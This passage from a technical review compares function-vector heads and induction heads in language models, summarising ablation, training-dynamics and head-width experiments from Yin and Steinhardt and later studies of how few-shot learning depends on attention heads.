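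They gave every head two scores. The FV score is the average indirect effect. For the induction score, they showed the model a random sequence of 50 tokens, $r_1,\dots,r_{50}$, followed by a second copy, $r'_1,\dots,r'_{50}$. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came after the same token in the first copy. The score adds up this attention:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

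Here $\alpha_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the head's attention weight from $r'_i$ to $r_{i+1}$. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 1,000 random sequences and divided it by the head's total attention, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

The top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But in most models, the FV heads also had high induction scores, at around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads, and the induction heads had similarly high FV scores. Disabling one kind of head therefore also removes some of the behaviour associated with the other.

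Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by fixing each head's output at its average over the task prompts. They used 26 tasks to compute the FV scores and 19 others to measure the damage, with 100 ten-shot prompts per task. Of the 19, eleven came from Todd and colleagues' collection, four were variations on tasks in that collection, and four tested whether the model could track which items in a text belong together.

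In the first round, disabling the highest-scoring FV heads reduced accuracy more than disabling the highest-scoring induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads. As more heads were disabled, the accuracy losses from disabling FV heads and induction heads converged, partly because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

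In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this overlap by sparing the top 2% of FV heads when disabling induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when disabling FV heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head had similar effects. The findings also held when they set the heads' outputs to zero or replaced them with those of other heads.

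The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because the FV score measures a head's effect on answers, while the induction score measures where the head attends. Using separate evaluation tasks doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would rank induction heads by their causal effect on copying. But the difference in scoring doesn't easily explain why the gap grows with model size.

Starting accuracy could explain part of that growth. If ablation halves the accuracy of two models, one that started at 80% loses 40 percentage points, while one that started at 30% loses only 15. Dividing each loss by the model's accuracy before ablation would correct for this difference.

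### Head width and the exceptions in Pythia

FV scores show no clear trend with size in these 12 models, so higher scores don't explain the growing importance of FV heads. Scores were very low in Pythia 70M and low in Llama 2 7B, while Pythia 1B and 1.4B had markedly higher maximum scores than the rest.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested transplants on 40 tasks, adding each model's function vector to shuffled-label prompts a third of the way up the network. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy they reached with correct demonstrations. Pythia 2.8B was the exception. Yet disabling FV heads hurt performance more than disabling induction heads in all 12 models, so Pythia 2.8B appears to depend on heads whose summed output doesn't work well when transplanted. The transplants used a preset layer and 2% of the heads, and other settings might have worked better.

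To explain both patterns, Yin and Steinhardt tentatively suggest that function vectors are stronger in models whose heads are wide relative to the number of parameters. The second-to-last column of the table shows head width divided by the number of parameters in billions.

| Model | Heads in total | Head width | Width per billion parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 64 | 914 | Very low FV scores |
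| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | 256 | High maximum FV score |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | 91 | High maximum FV score |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 1,200 | 64 | 40 | Transplants worked |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | 29 | Transplants recovered much less |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 128 | 19 | Transplants worked |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 128 | 18 | Low FV scores, but transplants worked |

The ratio is consistent with the results for Pythia 1B and 1.4B, but not with those for the full set of models. Pythia 70M has by far the highest ratio, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop FV heads. The ratio is lower in Pythia 6.9B than in 2.8B, although transplants worked better in the 6.9B model. Absolute width doesn't explain the failure either, because the heads in GPT-2 XL are narrower than those in Pythia 2.8B.

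Pythia 410M and 1.4B provide a cleaner comparison, since both have 24 layers and 384 heads. The larger model's higher maximum score therefore can't be due to the effect being spread over fewer heads. Its wider heads could explain the difference, but it also has more than three times as many parameters. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to train models of the same size with different head widths.

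### Why earlier work credited induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt repeated this measurement on 10,000 texts while disabling either induction heads or FV heads. In the smallest models, disabling either kind had little more effect than disabling random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected the measure more than disabling FV heads did, although this difference shrank as models grew. Few-shot accuracy in the same models depended more on FV heads.

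A later experiment helps explain the disagreement. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained models with reference sizes of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters and repeated the ablations. They also measured how much the error rose at each position in a text. In their 3B models, disabling FV heads raised the error by a roughly constant amount after the first part of the text, while the increase from disabling induction heads kept growing.

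Yin and Steinhardt calculate the fall as the error at the 50th token minus the error at the 500th, reversing the order of subtraction that Olsson and colleagues used. If ablation raises the error by $\delta_{50}$ at the 50th token and by $\delta_{500}$ at the 500th, the measure changes by

$$\Delta S = \delta_{50} - \delta_{500}$$

If disabling FV heads raises the error by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the measure doesn't change. If disabling induction heads raises the error by 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the measure falls by 0.2. Induction heads then look more important, although disabling them did less damage at the 50th token and the same damage at the 500th. The measure therefore detects heads whose contribution grows with the length of the text, and can miss heads that help equally throughout.

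Another reason is that some heads behave like both kinds. Earlier studies found that disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, but they didn't exclude heads that also scored highly as FV heads. Todd and colleagues found that three of GPT-J's ten FV heads had high induction scores: 0.49 in layer 8, 0.56 in layer 12 and 0.31 in layer 24. The late position of the layer 24 head makes sense if the head works partly by copying, which leaves little for later layers to do.

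All ten of these heads attend mostly to the demonstrated answers in few-shot prompts, but several don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. A researcher who looked only at their attention on few-shot prompts could easily mistake them for induction heads.

Model size also contributed to the confusion. Much of the detailed work on induction heads used small models, and in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads mattered about as much as FV heads.

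### How the heads develop during training

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight published checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each of the seven Pythia model sizes. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and FV heads at around step 16,000, or 11%. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while FV scores rose gradually until the end of training. The steps are approximate because there were only eight checkpoints, but induction heads appeared before FV heads in all seven models.

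Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, well before FV heads became strong. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the initial improvement and FV heads the later ones. If so, disabling induction heads at a checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 16,000 should lower accuracy more than disabling them in the finished model.

They also followed individual heads through training. Many heads that ended up with high FV scores had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. They found no heads that changed from FV heads to induction heads, and those that finished as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

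Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this history. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and that a model first learns simple copying, then converts some of the copying heads to a more effective mechanism. This would explain the order in which the heads appear and why the change goes in only one direction, but not why some FV heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

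The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some additional mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention has to serve several purposes, even though they can still perform induction. This would explain why FV and induction scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that disabling only FV heads without high induction scores still damages few-shot accuracy. But their control spared only the top 2% of induction heads, and a typical FV head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. Many of the disabled heads could therefore still have had some induction behaviour, which weakens the objection.

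Kapl and colleagues' models also provide evidence about where FV heads come from. They grew one 3B model from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of four and then training the copies independently, so they could trace each head to an ancestor in the original four layers. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads came from just two ancestors, both in the third layer. Six of the 12 strongest FV heads came from two different ancestors, both in the fourth layer, so at least half of these FV heads didn't descend from the model's main early induction heads. FV heads again emerged later than induction heads. However, the FV heads' own ancestors may still have shown some induction behaviour, and heads may develop differently in a model grown this way than in ordinary training.

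### Dependence can change without a change in size

Kapl and colleagues compared this "grown" model with an ordinary 36-layer model and a "looped" one, which runs the same block of eight layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers computed FV scores on 29 tasks and measured few-shot performance on 19 others, with the same control for heads that score highly on both measures.

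Disabling FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did in all three models, which supports Yin and Steinhardt's main finding. But when Kapl and colleagues disabled larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more performance than the ordinary one. The grown and ordinary models have the same final size and design, so size can't explain why they depend differently on induction heads. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be chance variation between runs.

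The grown model also finished with lower FV scores than the ordinary model, but it did better at few-shot learning. As in Yin and Steinhardt's models, the strength of individual heads was a poor predictor of the model's ability.

These experiments can't confirm that FV heads become more important with size, because the 3B models also differ from the smaller ones in training data, vocabulary and context length.

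### Ablation in models of up to 72 billion parameters

The largest model Yin and Steinhardt studied has 7 billion parameters. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, 2026) disabled heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. They mainly wanted to compare attention heads with recordings of human brain activity, but they also measured how much the models depend on FV heads.

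The models had to complete abstract patterns, such as continuing "cup cup cup pen cup cup cup" with "pen". Each prompt gave three solved examples of the same pattern with different words, then a new sequence and four possible answers. The researchers estimated each head's indirect effect from gradients, which is much faster than replacing heads one at a time. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19 of the top 20 heads were the same with either method.

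That model initially answered 71.5% of the prompts correctly. Setting the outputs of its top 125 FV heads (2.4% of its 5,120 heads) to zero reduced its accuracy to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among the four options. Disabling the top 800 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas disabling 800 random heads left it a little below 50%.

Disabling FV heads reduced few-shot performance more than disabling random heads in all 17 models. The average gap peaked at 42.6 percentage points, when 12.5% of the heads were disabled. The peak was 20.7 points for the heads behind concept vectors, which represent a task more independently of its format, and 11.2 points for heads that attend to repeated items in the sequence.

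This is good evidence that models of around 70 billion parameters can depend on a small share of their heads for a few-shot task. But the test was harsher than Yin and Steinhardt's, because Pinier and colleagues chose the heads for this task and set their outputs to zero at every token rather than replacing them with averages. The random sets of heads also weren't spread across layers in the same way as the FV heads.

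The experiment also doesn't show whether the gap between FV heads and induction heads keeps growing above 7 billion parameters. Attending to repeated items is only loosely related to induction, and Pinier and colleagues didn't rank heads by induction score. Accuracy before ablation didn't rise steadily with size. The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored 74.5% at 32 billion parameters but 54.0% at 72 billion, so it would be hard to attribute differences in ablation damage between these models to size.

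### Tasks on which induction heads may matter more

In most of Yin and Steinhardt's evaluation tasks, each query has its own answer, which usually doesn't appear in the demonstrations. For example, an induction head can't produce "Nairobi" by copying from a prompt whose only capitals are Paris, Tokyo and Lima. In text classification, by contrast, the demonstrations contain every possible answer.

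Yang and colleagues found evidence of this difference in models of up to 34 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, induction heads overlapped strongly with the heads that identify the possible labels, but much less with those that choose between them. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% of heads for identifying labels and only the top 50% for choosing one. Since disabling the label-identifying heads makes most answers invalid, induction heads could be important for classification even if they contribute little to finding a capital or an antonym. This is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's average, but limits how far it applies to other tasks.

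The result also depends on how induction heads are defined. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They identified each kind by its causal effect on copying in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were then given a list of words and had to continue a second list that corresponded to it, for instance by translating each word into English.

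In Llama 2 7B, disabling token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation largely intact. Disabling concept heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but had little effect on exact copying. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, while the effects of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score uses random tokens, so it mainly identifies token heads. The small damage they measured from disabling high-scoring heads therefore doesn't show that copying, in the broader sense that includes copying concepts, is unimportant for few-shot tasks.

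Feucht and colleagues also found that some concept heads in OLMo 2 7B began as token heads during training. Many FV heads in Pythia developed in a similar way, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

A third kind of head carries a function instead of a word. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems whose demonstrated answers are all one too high. It found a group of heads that add the "+1" to the residual stream at the equals sign, each contributing a different part. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all have this mechanism, though part of it was weaker in Mistral. None of these heads belonged to the set of FV heads. A model can therefore transfer a rule from its demonstrations through heads that the usual FV score doesn't select, so ablating only the FV heads would underestimate how much the model relies on representations of functions.

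### Heads that oppose the right answer

Ablation can also underestimate the effect of a group of heads when some of them counteract the others. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such heads in Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7", and the model had to label a fifth pair. "Hierarchical" rules compared the numbers with a threshold or with each other, while "modular" rules depended on whether their sum was divisible by a certain number.

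Wang selected heads that respond to the demonstrated labels, then divided them into "writers", which support the right label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. The table shows how setting each group's outputs to zero changed the right label's log probability minus the wrong label's, averaged over 500 new prompts.

| Model and type of rule | Writers disabled | Cancellers disabled | Both disabled |
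|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, hierarchical | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 1B, hierarchical | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Pythia 1.4B, hierarchical | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Pythia 410M, modular | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Pythia 1B, modular | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Pythia 1.4B, modular | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

In Pythia 410M on hierarchical rules, disabling both groups had no effect on average because the two changes cancelled out. A researcher who disabled them together could wrongly conclude that none of these heads mattered. Disabling the cancellers alone raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. However, the models were not very good at these tasks. With no heads disabled, Pythia 410M scored 54.6% on hierarchical rules, where guessing would give about 50%.

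Writers had their largest effect in Pythia 1B, which has the widest heads of the three models. Their effect was also slightly larger in the 1.4B model than in the 410M model, which has the same number of heads, each half as wide. Both results fit Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion about head width, though three models are too few to separate the effect of width from that of other differences between them.

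The usual FV score should exclude most cancellers, because it ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer. But the score is an average over many tasks, and a head's role can change between tasks. In Pythia 410M, the heads that opposed the right label on one set of rules supported the right answer when Wang tested them on antonyms. A list of FV heads chosen by their average effect could therefore include heads that hinder some tasks. Ablating the whole list would then understate how much those tasks depend on the heads that help them.
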